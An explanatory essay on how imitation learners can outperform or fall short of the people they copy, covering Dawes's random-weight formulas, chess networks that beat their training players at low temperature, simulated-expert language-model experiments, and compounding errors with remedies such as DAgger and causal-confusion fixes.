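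Kaufmann and Wittmann also corrected for measurement error and other flaws in the studies. On a subset of 44 tasks, this raised the estimated gain from 0.07 to 0.23, and experts now gained more than novices (0.22 against 0.17) instead of less. The corrected figures estimate what studies with perfect measurements would find, so a user should expect the smaller, uncorrected gain. The reversal also leaves it unclear whether experts benefit less than novices.

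### Formulas with random weights

Dawes at first explained the success of these models much as Goldberg did. He thought that experts follow valid principles, but poorly, and that the formula extracts those principles. By 1972 he had tested this explanation and wrote that he had been wrong.

Dawes asked what would happen if the weights didn't come from the expert. For each of several studies, a research assistant generated 10,000 formulas with weights of random size. The direction of each weight was fixed in advance, so that a higher test score, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour. His 1979 article, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gives the average validities for five studies.

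| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by students in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by students in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of admitted students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
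| Value of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights beat the judges in four of the five studies and tied with them in the ellipse task. The random weights did clearly worse than the models of the judges only in that task, where people had spent days learning a rule from feedback. Giving every cue the same weight did better still in all five studies.

A formula with random weights is as consistent as a model of the judge, so any difference in accuracy between them must come from the weights. On average, the experts' weights were no better than random ones. The gain over the judges in these studies therefore came from using a fixed formula with the right cues, each weighted in the right direction. Copying the expert's weights added little accuracy, and in the two Oregon studies it reduced it.

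The sizes of the weights matter little because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to rank cases similarly. If $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated cues with the same spread, then $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ have a correlation of 0.80, even though each gives double weight to a different cue. When the cues are positively correlated, as test scores and grades usually are, the correlation between the two sums is even higher.

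The directions of the weights matter far more than their sizes. If Dawes had chosen the directions at random too, the average validity would have been zero, because every formula would have had an equally likely opposite. He supplied them from prior knowledge, whereas a model of the judge has to learn them from the judgements. Copying an expert can therefore be very useful, but it may add almost nothing for someone who already knows the directions. Imprecise weights also do unusually little harm in tasks with only a few cues. A neural network with random weights can't play chess, so Dawes's result doesn't suggest that larger models learn little from the experts they imitate.

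Dawes argued that experts contribute mainly by knowing what to look for. He cited a study in which pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, scored several features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula fitted to survival times did predict survival from the features the pathologists had scored. A model of their overall ratings couldn't recover this link between the features and survival, and Kaufmann and Wittmann put its gain over the pathologists at −0.01.

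### Steady bias and skill that the formula misses

Random variation cancels out because it is unrelated to the cues, but a steady bias remains if it is related to them. Suppose a teacher always takes a point off for untidy handwriting, and also marks a point higher or lower depending on her mood. A formula that has handwriting among its cues will drop the effect of mood and keep the penalty. If handwriting isn't among the cues and is unrelated to those that are, the penalty acts as noise and drops out too. The errors a copy removes therefore depend partly on the information it receives.

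In the 1910s, American experts judged ears of corn to predict the size of the crop. Armstrong recounts how a researcher named Hughes had them rate 500 ears and then fitted a formula to a typical expert's ratings. The formula matched the experts' ratings closely but correlated only weakly with the yield. It showed that they gave too much weight to the length of the ear. Because the experts largely agreed, averaging their ratings would have kept the same mistake.

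Applying a mistaken rule consistently can even make it more harmful. Armstrong describes a study in which 116 interviewers rated the prospects of 26,197 conscripts to the Israeli military. Measured against later disciplinary offences such as desertion, the interviewers' ratings had a validity of 0.230, while those of models of the interviewers had a validity of only 0.216. The interviewers had favoured conscripts who seemed independent, a trait that Armstrong saw no reason to connect with discipline, and the models did so every time. He also says that academic reviewers are biased against surprising findings, so inconsistency among reviewers helps researchers with such findings, because one reviewer may eventually accept the paper.

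The formula also loses good judgement that it can't express. In Meehl's standard example, a formula that predicts races from horses' past results will do badly if a horse has just broken its leg, while anyone at the track can see the problem. Armstrong says no researcher had found such cases to be a serious problem in practice, but they are rare by definition, so a study of ordinary cases would seldom include one.

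How a researcher represents the cues can matter as much as which cues are included. In the bankruptcy study, the loan officers classified 74% of the companies correctly and the models fitted to their judgements 72%, and only 23% of the models beat their officers. Goldberg noticed that many of the financial ratios had a few extreme values, which a weighted sum handles badly. After he rescaled the ratios and refitted the formulas to the same judgements, 72% of the models beat their officers. The original formulas had missed some of the skill in the officers' judgements. A neural network can represent far more complex patterns than a weighted sum and so can capture more of an expert's skill, but it needs many more examples to avoid learning the expert's noise as well.

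## How a model of many people outvotes and combines them

In Goldberg's study, the average rating of 29 psychologists was more accurate than the typical psychologist's because some of their errors cancelled out. A neural network that imitates many people can gain in the same way, without anyone computing an average. Abreu and colleagues describe three ways such a network can outperform the people it imitates, and compare each to something a group of people could do. Skill denoising is like the group voting, skill selection is like leaving each question to the member who knows the subject, and skill generalisation is like two members each supplying a fact the other doesn't know.

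### A low temperature works like a vote

Suppose three chess players often reach the same position. Each finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes a mistake that the other two don't make.

| Move | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Imitator at temperature 1 | At 0.5 | Close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best move | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 57% | 100% |
| Mistake A | 60% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 14% | 0% |
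| Mistake B | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% | 14% | 0% |
| Mistake C | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% | 14% | 0% |

At temperature one, a perfect imitator finds the best move no more often than the players do. But each mistake has only 20% of the combined probability, so the best move is the most probable. With the temperature close to zero, the network always plays it, even though each player usually gets the position wrong.

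Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, but the best move only needs more votes than any other move, and in the table it wins with 40%. According to their Proposition 2, sampling at every temperature below some threshold beats the best demonstrator if and only if always choosing the most probable answer does.

A single informed player can win such a vote if everyone else guesses. Suppose ten players face a position with 30 legal moves. One knows the right move, and the other nine choose at random. The nine guessers give each move 3% of the vote, and the informed player adds 10% to the right move, which leads with 13%. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which each demonstrator is reliable on some inputs and guesses on the rest.

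Zhang's chess networks write each move one character at a time, so a low temperature doesn't always select the most probable move. Suppose the pawn move e4 has a probability of 45%, the knight move Nf3 30% and the knight move Nc3 25%. At a very low temperature the network first writes "N", because the two knight moves total 55%, and then "f3", although e4 was the most probable move. The same thing can happen in a long answer from a language model, so people sometimes have a model answer a question many times at a higher temperature and take the most common final answer.

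### Chess networks that outplay the people they copied

Zhang and colleagues trained three of the chess networks described earlier, one each on games by players rated at most 1000, 1300 and 1500. A rating estimates a player's strength from past results, and under the usual formula a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% of the points. To rate the networks, the researchers first measured the Lichess rating of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, at three strength settings. Each network then played 100 games against Stockfish at each setting.

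At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, though elsewhere the paper puts the first at about 1450. Even the lower figure is about 450 points above the strongest player in the first network's data, enough to score about 93% of the points against that player. The first network outperformed the players it was trained on only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them at any temperature.

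Another group had already seen the same effect. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a family of nine networks, each trained on 12 million games from one rating level between 1100 and 1900. Maia plays the move it predicts is most likely. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report that each version plays above the level of its training games. They compare the 1100 version to a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), that version had a Lichess rating of 1487 in blitz, a fast form of chess. Because Lichess users can play Maia directly, its rating doesn't depend on the method Zhang and colleagues used, so the two results support each other.

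Human crowds can do this too. Zhang and colleagues imagine a beginner who plays whichever move an auditorium full of 1000-rated players shouts loudest. In 2025 grandmaster Magnus Carlsen played a real team of some 143,000 people, and the game ended in a draw after six and a half weeks (Michigan Public, 2025). It wasn't a clean test of voting, because the team had advisers (The Week in Chess, *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves*, 2025), and people who followed the same advice weren't voting independently.

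### Which moves improve

A vote helps most where a few players would blunder and the rest would not. To test whether the chess networks gained this way, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the 1000 network had played at a temperature of 0.001. For each of its moves, they sampled 100 moves from the same network at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each.

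| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Network plays Stockfish's top choice | Network plays one of Stockfish's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

The gain averaged only about two percentage points per move but exceeded five in some positions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from large gains in a few positions. In one of their examples, an opponent has pinned a rook against the queen, and only one rook move avoids a heavy loss. Lowering the temperature concentrates the network's probability on that move. A game lasts about 38 moves for each side, and one lost queen can decide it, so it makes sense that removing occasional blunders raises the rating so much.

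### Why the 1500 network gained nothing

A vote removes fewer mistakes when players make fewer scattered ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who also makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who does. The gap between 1500 and 2000 would then come from knowledge that hardly any player below 1500 has.

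They tested part of this explanation by measuring how much the players' choices varied. For a position $x$ in which players choose move $y$ with frequency $f(y \mid x)$, the measure is

$$\frac{-\sum_y f(y \mid x) \log_2 f(y \mid x)}{\log_2 |\mathcal{Y}|}$$

where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of legal moves. It is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if they play all legal moves equally often. The average was highest in the data capped at 1000, lower at 1300 and lowest at 1500.

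This agrees with the explanation but is weak evidence for it. The researchers could only use positions with more than 100 recorded moves. Most middlegame positions occur just once, so the measure mainly covers openings and endgames. The measure also rises with harmless variety, such as when half the players open with one good move and half with another, even though the vote then has no mistake to correct.

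All three networks ended up near 1500, and they were probably limited by what the weaker players' games contained, not by their size or by playing without seeing the board. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) took Zhang's three networks and another with 50 million parameters, which its developer had trained on Lichess games without a rating limit. They trained copies of all four further on grandmasters' games. The copies of the unrestricted network did clearly better against Stockfish than the copies of Zhang's, so networks of this size can play better than Zhang's did.

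Zhang and colleagues also varied the temperature of several language models, with 163 million to 7 billion parameters, on questions about Wikipedia passages. Lower temperatures gave better answers, which shows that the models' most probable answers were better than their average ones. But the researchers had no demonstrators to compare the models with, so the test can't show whether any model outperformed its source.

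### A hundred experts who each know a fifth of the facts

Chess data don't show which player knew what, so Abreu and colleagues invented a world of about 25,000 people, places and other things, connected by 54,500 facts. They replaced all the real names with fictional ones so that a language model couldn't already have learned the facts. Simulated experts wrote paragraphs of simple sentences about this world, stating, for example, who governs a certain city. When an expert didn't know a fact, the researchers replaced the correct name with a random wrong one of the same kind, such as another country.

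One experiment tested voting by giving each expert a random selection of the facts and training GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero, but only close to 20% at temperature one.

About 20 of the 100 experts know any given fact and agree on it, while the other 80 spread their votes over many wrong names. Such agreement is rare in a small group. With five experts, two or more know a given fact only 26% of the time. When just one knows it, the right answer gets no more votes than each wrong one.

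This is close to the best possible case for a vote, since the experts were equally good, covered the same topics and made their mistakes independently. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people who don't know a subject often share the same misconception about it. In the earlier example of ten chess players, if two of the nine who don't know the right move make the same mistake instead of guessing, that mistake wins the vote with 22%, against 12% for the right move.

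### Relying on whoever knows the subject

The right move can still win if the player who knows it appears more often in the data. If the position comes up five times as often in that player's games as in each of the others' games, the right move has 37% and the shared mistake 16%. Nobody has to label the knowledgeable player for this to happen, because the right move appears more often than the shared mistake in the training data for this position.

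Abreu and colleagues' Theorem 2.1 gives the general condition for a source of two people, *a* and *b*. An earlier section explained what it requires, namely that people tend to write more about what they know better. Its proof takes only a few steps. On each input, a perfect imitator answers as *a* with probability $g(a \mid x)$ and as *b* with probability $g(b \mid x)$. It differs from *a* only when it answers as *b*, so it beats *a* on the whole test if

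$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[g(b \mid x)\,(r_x(f_b) - r_x(f_a))\big] > 0$$

It beats *b* if the same holds with *a* and *b* exchanged. Adding the two inequalities gives the theorem's condition. The sum can be positive when only one of them holds, so the condition is necessary but not sufficient.

For the experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert a different level of knowledge in each. An expert who knew a share $s$ of an area wrote down each fact in it with probability

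$$p = \alpha s + (1 - \alpha)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how closely experts keep to what they know. At $\alpha = 1$, an expert who knows 90% of one area and nothing about another writes down 90% of the facts in the first and none in the second. At $\alpha = 0.8$, the expert writes down 92% and 20%. This difference has a large effect because there are far more areas an expert doesn't know than areas they do. If experts knew 1% of the areas perfectly and nothing about the others, about 95% of what they wrote at $\alpha = 0.8$ would be false.

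The researchers tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.8 to 1, with experts who knew either 1% or 10% of all facts. Accuracy rose steadily with $\alpha$, and with enough experts the model answered almost everything correctly. So even someone who knows 1% of a subject can be useful, if others know the rest and everyone mostly sticks to what they know.

But the experiment doesn't cleanly separate this effect from voting. Abreu and colleagues motivate the experiment with misconceptions that many people share, but they don't describe giving several experts the same false belief. The false facts appear to be random again, so a vote could have removed many of them. If the experts shared misconceptions, the result would depend more on each expert keeping to their own field.

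### Choosing between grandmasters

*Mixture of Masters* tests something similar on real games. Frisoni and colleagues made ten copies of a chess network and trained each further on a different grandmaster's moves, using about 1,200 to 11,000 games per player. They joined the five strongest copies with a small added network called a router, which weights the copies at each step and uses only the top two. The researchers gave it no information about which grandmaster suits which position.

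A win against Stockfish counted as 1 point and a draw as half. At Stockfish's lowest setting, the original network scored 54.1% of the possible points, the ten copies scored between 57.8% and 65.6%, and the joined network scored 69.1%. The joined network also beat a network trained on all the grandmasters' games together, and one whose weights were the average of the separate copies. Joining copies trained on random portions of the same games worked less well, so the gain came partly from keeping each player's games together.

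The experiment shows that it helps to choose between imitations of several players, but it does not show a network exceeding its source. The games in the data had an average rating of 2,817, far above anything these networks achieved, and Frisoni and colleagues warn against comparing their ratings with those from other set-ups. Each of the ten copies lost between 13% and 22% of its games through illegal moves alone. Ordinary language models have to learn to choose between imitations inside a single network, from clues such as topic and style.

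### Putting together what two people know

Unlike voting and choosing, combining can produce a right answer that nobody in the source gave. In the earlier example of the river that runs through a woman's birthplace, one writer knew the town and another knew the river. Abreu and colleagues call this a two-hop fact, because finding the answer means going from the woman to the town and then from the town to the river.

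They gave each simulated expert one area and trained a billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on 6 million paragraphs of single facts. They added 80,000 two-hop facts whose halves both belonged to the same expert, to teach the model how two-hop questions work. They then tested it on two-hop facts whose halves belonged to different experts, which no expert knew and which had not appeared in training.

| Method | Accuracy on facts no single expert knew |
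|---|---|
| Always giving the commonest answer of the right kind | 20% |
| Standard training | 34% |
| Training with the single facts phrased in varied ways | 37% |
| Writing down the intermediate name first | over 60% |

The model answered almost every question about single facts correctly, so its failures came from not connecting facts it had learned. Adding more two-hop examples to the training data steadily improved accuracy, but experts can only supply as many examples as their own areas contain. Rephrasing the two-hop examples made no difference.

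Abreu and colleagues also have a theory of when a model should learn to make the connection. A learner could memorise every two-hop fact as a separate entry, or it could store the single facts and look up one after the other. If it prefers whichever method takes less storage, it will learn to connect facts once

$$|D| \geq |F| + \kappa$$

where $|D|$ is the number of two-hop examples, $|F|$ the number of single facts and $\kappa$ the fixed cost of chaining two look-ups. With 80,000 examples and 54,500 facts, the condition holds unless chaining costs as much as storing more than 25,000 entries. Yet the model got only 34% right. A preference for simple solutions therefore can't be the whole story for a real network trained in the usual way.

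Writing down the intermediate name helps because it splits the problem into questions that individual experts could answer. Once the model has written the town's name, it only needs to recall which river runs through it. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns combining into selecting. The distinction hardly matters for exceeding the source, since no expert could have given the final answer. Language models that reason in writing before they answer can use the same approach.

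The framework does not cover the discovery of new skills. In the river example, the data contained both halves of the answer. For a new way of attacking in chess or a new method of proof in mathematics, the data may not contain the parts a model would need to combine. The distinction isn't sharp, since a proof can consist entirely of known steps in an untried order. But the experiments tested chains of only two facts, and the model often failed unless it wrote down the middle step. These results give little reason to expect long, original chains from imitation alone.

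### Mistakes that most people make

A vote keeps any mistake that most voters share. If all three players in the first table made mistake A, their combined probabilities would be 60% for mistake A and 40% for the best move. The imitator would play the best move 40% of the time at temperature one, 31% at 0.5, and almost never near zero.

Taking more votes doesn't help when a language model is more likely to give one particular wrong answer than the right one. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that, in this case, the chance that the right answer wins the vote falls towards zero as the model answers the same question more times.

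Maia's predictions show how common shared mistakes are in chess. Anderson and colleagues report that when a player makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen where the opponent can take it, Maia predicts that exact mistake more than a quarter of the time. Since Maia predicts the move it rates most likely, a vote among similar players would presumably produce the same blunder in those cases. The remaining blunders are more individual, and a vote can remove many of them. In one position, the Maia versions predict that players rated below about 1500 will fall for a tempting but wrong pawn move. A network that copied those players at a low temperature would play that move every time.

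Language models have the same problem with popular misconceptions. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. When the question was what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot, GPT-3's answer was that they may develop arthritis. At temperature zero, and with a prompt written to encourage true answers, GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. Part of that gap arose because the researchers had discarded many questions that GPT-3 got right. But the result fits the earlier point that a better imitator also copies people's mistakes more faithfully.

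Later models improved, but apparently not through imitation alone. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the base model was only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, but became much better after reinforcement learning based on people's ratings of its answers. The base model must have contained much of the relevant knowledge already, because ratings alone can hardly teach a model hundreds of medical and historical facts. Its training text includes both medical references and family advice about cracking knuckles, and the later training made it answer more like the references.

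### Rare good moves and incompatible plans

Voting also discards excellent answers that few people would find. If one strong player in ten would see a winning sacrifice and five would play the same safe move, an imitator at a temperature close to zero almost never makes the sacrifice. Frisoni and colleagues argue that chess networks trained on huge numbers of players lose unusual but effective ideas in this way, and they give this as a reason to model grandmasters separately.

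At temperature one the sacrifice would still appear in a tenth of the attempts, so 20 attempts would include it at least once 88% of the time, and someone who could recognise the best attempt would then find it. Picking the best of many attempts can work if the right answer has any probability, whereas a vote works only if the right answer is the most probable one. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) makes the same comparison for language models. However, recognising the best attempt requires a way to measure success, which a purely imitative learner doesn't have.

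Averaging can even produce an action that nobody would take. Suppose a car approaches a fallen tree, and half the recorded drivers steer left around it while half steer right. Write left as −1, straight ahead as 0 and right as +1. If the model must output a single steering angle $m$, and training minimises the squared error, its average loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(m + 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(m - 1)^2 = m^2 + 1$$

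This is lowest at $m = 0$, so the single number that best fits the drivers' behaviour sends the model straight into the tree, even though every driver in the data avoided it.

The model fails because it has to output a single number. If it gives separate probabilities to left, straight and right, training with cross-entropy loss leads it to 50%, 0% and 50%. It then picks one side and gets past the tree. Language models and Zhang's chess networks work this way, so they don't average two words or two moves into something in between. Robots often need continuous outputs such as angles and forces, so how the model represents its output matters much more for them.

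Even a model that gives each action its own probability can mix plans over several steps. Suppose half the drivers turn left early and the others turn right late. A model whose input includes the road ahead but not its own earlier steering might start to the left, straighten up and then go right. A language model's input includes everything it has written so far, which usually lets it continue the plan it began. But earlier steps can fit more than one plan. A chess opening may suit both a quick attack and a slow defence, and the most popular move at each turn may come from players with different plans.

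## Where a copy falls short of the person copied

A chess network that opens with one player's attack and continues with another's defence can end up in a position that neither player would have reached, with few or no examples to guide its next move. Any imitator that makes a mistake faces the same difficulty, and over a long task the mistakes can build up.

### How small mistakes build up

Suppose a neural network learns to steer a car from recordings of a human driver. The driver keeps near the middle of the lane, so nearly every recorded picture shows the road from there. If the network steers slightly wrong and the car drifts towards the edge, the camera shows a view that the recordings barely cover. The network is then more likely to steer wrong again, which takes the car further from the middle.

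Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the learner departs from the demonstrator's action, averaged over the situations the demonstrator encounters. Let $T$ be the number of steps, each costing between 0 and 1. The learner's expected total cost $J(\hat\pi)$ then satisfies

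$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's policy. For $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the extra cost can be as high as 10. If each mistake affected only its own step, it would be 0.1.

The number of wrong steps can grow roughly with the square of the task's length when the learner can't undo its mistakes. Suppose a learner has a 0.1% chance of making its first mistake at each step of a 100-step task, and gets every step after that mistake wrong. It makes a mistake in $1 - 0.999^{100} = 9.5\%$ of runs and gets about half the steps wrong in each of those, which averages 4.9 wrong steps across all runs. If the task is twice as long, a run is almost twice as likely to include a mistake and has twice as many steps to get wrong, so the average rises to 18.8.

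### Correcting the learner in its own situations

More recordings of good driving don't solve the problem, because they show the same middle of the lane. The method that Ross and colleagues proposed, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects examples from the places where the learner ends up:

1. Train a first policy on the demonstrator's own runs.
2. Let the learner act, and have the demonstrator say what they would have done in each situation it reaches.
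3. Add these answers to all the earlier data and train again.
4. Repeat the second and third steps.

The limit on the extra cost then becomes $uT\varepsilon$. The learner's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to is $\varepsilon$, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. This limit follows from considering runs that the learner starts and the demonstrator finishes. Moving the handover one step later changes a single action, which is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ and, if wrong, adds at most $u$ to the total cost. Moving it through all $T$ steps therefore adds at most $uT\varepsilon$.

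With the earlier numbers, the limit is 0.1 instead of 10 if $u = 1$, and 0.5 if the demonstrator needs a few steps to recover and $u = 5$. If one wrong action can ruin the whole run, $u$ is 100 and the limit is 10 again. DAgger therefore helps most where a competent driver could still get back on the road. The error rate in the learner's own situations may also be higher than the rate on the demonstrator's runs, so the two limits aren't directly comparable for the same learner.

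Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. A human demonstrated the steering, and a simple program learned to steer from small images of the screen. With behaviour cloning, the program kept falling off no matter how many laps of human driving it trained on, because the laps were all much alike. With DAgger, it no longer fell off after 15 rounds of training, each one lap long. In a version of *Super Mario Bros.*, the player trained by behaviour cloning often got stuck against obstacles. The demonstrator always jumped from a distance, so the data did not show how to get past an obstacle from close up.

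The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the program read words letter by letter and used its guess for the previous letter to help identify the next. A program trained with the correct previous letter always supplied reached 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger raised this to 85.5%. A wrong guess changed only a small part of the input for the next letter, so mistakes had little chance to build up.

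DAgger is awkward when the demonstrator is a person. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that constant switching between the learner and the expert can make a machine oscillate, making it hard for the expert to give useful corrections. It also describes a variant in which the expert takes over only when the machine enters an unsafe state and hands back control once the machine is safe. Such variants tend to work well, although a long stretch of expert control can take the machine far from the situations it would reach by itself. Another remedy is to disturb the demonstrator's controls slightly, so that the recordings include recoveries.

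### When the penalty disappears

Foster and colleagues showed that the $T^2$ penalty isn't an unavoidable cost of learning from recordings. They analysed behaviour cloning with the cross-entropy loss. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, the learner's shortfall in reward is at most

$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner chooses from and $R$ the largest total reward a run can earn. The length of the task matters only through $R$ and $|\Pi|$. If a run earns a single reward for success, $R$ stays the same however long the task is. If every step can earn a reward, $R$ grows in proportion to $T$, not to $T^2$.

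The older analysis sets an upper limit on the share of wrong steps, then multiplies it by $T$ to limit the chance that a run contains any mistake. Foster and colleagues limit that chance directly. They can measure it on the demonstrator's runs because the learner and the demonstrator are in the same situations until they first disagree. Suppose there are enough data to bring the starting limit in each analysis down to 0.001. Ignoring constant factors, under the older analysis up to 10% of 100-step runs could contain a mistake, with a performance shortfall of up to 10. Under the newer one, the figures are 0.1% of runs and a shortfall of up to 0.1.

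The result needs two main conditions. The learner must be able to represent the demonstrator's policy exactly, and it must use the same network at every step, as language models do. Foster and colleagues also prove that, under these conditions, no method of querying the demonstrator does better for every set of policies. If the demonstrator acts differently at different times in the same situation, the quadratic penalty can return. The number of demonstrations needed then grows with $T^2$ when every step earns a reward, and querying doesn't remove this penalty either.

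In the experiments, the imitators had the same architecture as the neural networks they copied, which guaranteed the first condition. A simulated walking figure and a player of the Atari game *Beamrider* fell no further behind their demonstrators as the runs got longer. But a network that learned to close brackets in the right order fell further behind on longer sequences, which require a more complex network. People aren't networks of a known design, so the first condition will rarely hold exactly for human demonstrators. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* proves that when the condition fails, the data still contain enough information to prevent the build-up, but there is a limit to how much any efficient algorithm can reduce it.

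Robots have a further problem because a learner can't copy a person's steering angle exactly, as it can a chess move. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the resulting errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, and that longer demonstrations don't prevent this. If each step enlarged a deviation by 10%, a deviation of one millimetre would grow to almost 14 metres after 100 steps. This is a worst case, and the walking figure shows that continuous control doesn't always produce it. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies. One is to have the robot predict several actions at once, and the other is to collect demonstrations that explore more situations.

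*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) allows for errors in the demonstrator's answers. An early error can spoil the rest of a recording, but a learner that asks about its current situation gets a fresh answer. The paper proves that asking can let a learner avoid copying runs that are entirely spoiled. The case for querying the demonstrator is therefore strongest when the demonstrator is unreliable or the learner can't represent the demonstrator's policy.

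### A teacher that corrects the student's own text

A language model has the same problem when it continues its own writing, and researchers call it exposure bias. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) derives a worst case for models that learn reasoning from a teacher's texts, in which the gap between student and teacher grows with the square of the text's length.

A person would find it tedious to correct every token a model writes, but another model can do it easily. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token at each point. As in DAgger, the student trains on the situations it actually reaches. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) uses this method to restore reasoning ability in models whose weights have been compressed to very few bits. Developers now use it to train production models, according to *CoRD*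 (2026).

That paper also found that the student's behaviour was initially 1.5 to 2.4 times further from the teacher's on texts the teacher had begun than on texts the student had begun itself. On-policy distillation left most of this gap in place. Under this method, a student that never starts a certain kind of proof gets no training in how to finish one.

Training on the teacher's texts can also work well. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) combined the skills of several teachers in one student and found that well-tuned training on the teachers' texts recovered those skills about as well as on-policy distillation. The quadratic worst case therefore poorly predicts the results when the student is already close to its teacher.

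### Information the learner doesn't have

A learner can also fail because the demonstrator knew something that the recording doesn't contain. Suppose a delivery driver hears on the radio which of two roads is closed. Each road is closed half the time, and the recording contains only the camera's view of the fork. A perfect imitator takes each road half the time and meets the barrier on half its trips. A driver without a radio might stop and ask, but the demonstrator never needed to, so the learner has no example of asking.

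DAgger only partly fixes this. When asked about the fork, the driver still answers based on what the radio says, and the learner still can't tell which answer applies. But once the learner has reached the barrier, the camera shows it, so the learner can learn the driver's advice to turn round. The *Super Mario Bros.* experiment had a similar imbalance. The demonstrator was a planning program that had access to the game's internal state and could simulate the future exactly, while the learner had only features of the screen image. DAgger still improved the learner a great deal.

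In his Arbital essay *Against mimicry*, Christiano doesn't consider the problem serious, because the AI can predict what the person would do given the AI's own sensor readings. This clearly defines the copy's behaviour, but a driver trained this way would still guess at the fork. A better remedy is to give the learner the missing information or withhold it from the demonstrator. If a person operates the machine by remote control and sees only what its sensors show, the recordings will include examples of stopping to look.

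### Mistaking an effect for a cause

More information can make an imitator worse. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine imagine a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. If the camera shows the dashboard, a network trained to imitate the driver can predict braking very well from the light. On the road, it brakes only when the light is already on, and the light comes on only when it brakes. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn to predict braking from other cues, such as a pedestrian in front of the car.

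The learner makes this mistake even though it sees everything the driver used, because it doesn't know which parts the driver acted on, and the recordings may not be enough to tell. The light and the braking nearly always occur together in the recordings, so testing the learner on new ones from the same driver wouldn't expose the mistake, which appears only when the learner is in control.

A car's recent path can mislead a network in the same way the light can. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and others that compared two networks of the same design in the realistic driving game *Grand Theft Auto V*.

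| Network's input | Error in predicting the driver (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the car's recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without it | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The network that was better at predicting the driver was much worse at driving. It did worse on all three measures of driving, although the numbers of collisions and interventions varied widely.

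The most common form of this mistake is to repeat the previous action, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the copycat problem. If a driver holds each action for 20 frames of video before changing it, a network that always repeats the last action is right on 95% of frames. It is wrong only when the driver starts to brake, turn or pull away, but if it controlled a car that began at rest, the car would never move.

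To remedy this, De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, then looked for the subset the demonstrator really used. They did this either by asking the demonstrator about situations where the subsets disagreed most, or by letting the network drive with different subsets and comparing the rewards. With 30 inputs there are over a billion subsets, so the researchers estimated how much each input helped or hurt instead of trying every subset.

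On two simple control tasks, a few dozen trial runs were enough to identify the right inputs. Asking the demonstrator questions also worked on those tasks, and required far fewer answers than DAgger, but it did not work on Atari games. Comparing rewards worked better, though it is no longer pure imitation.

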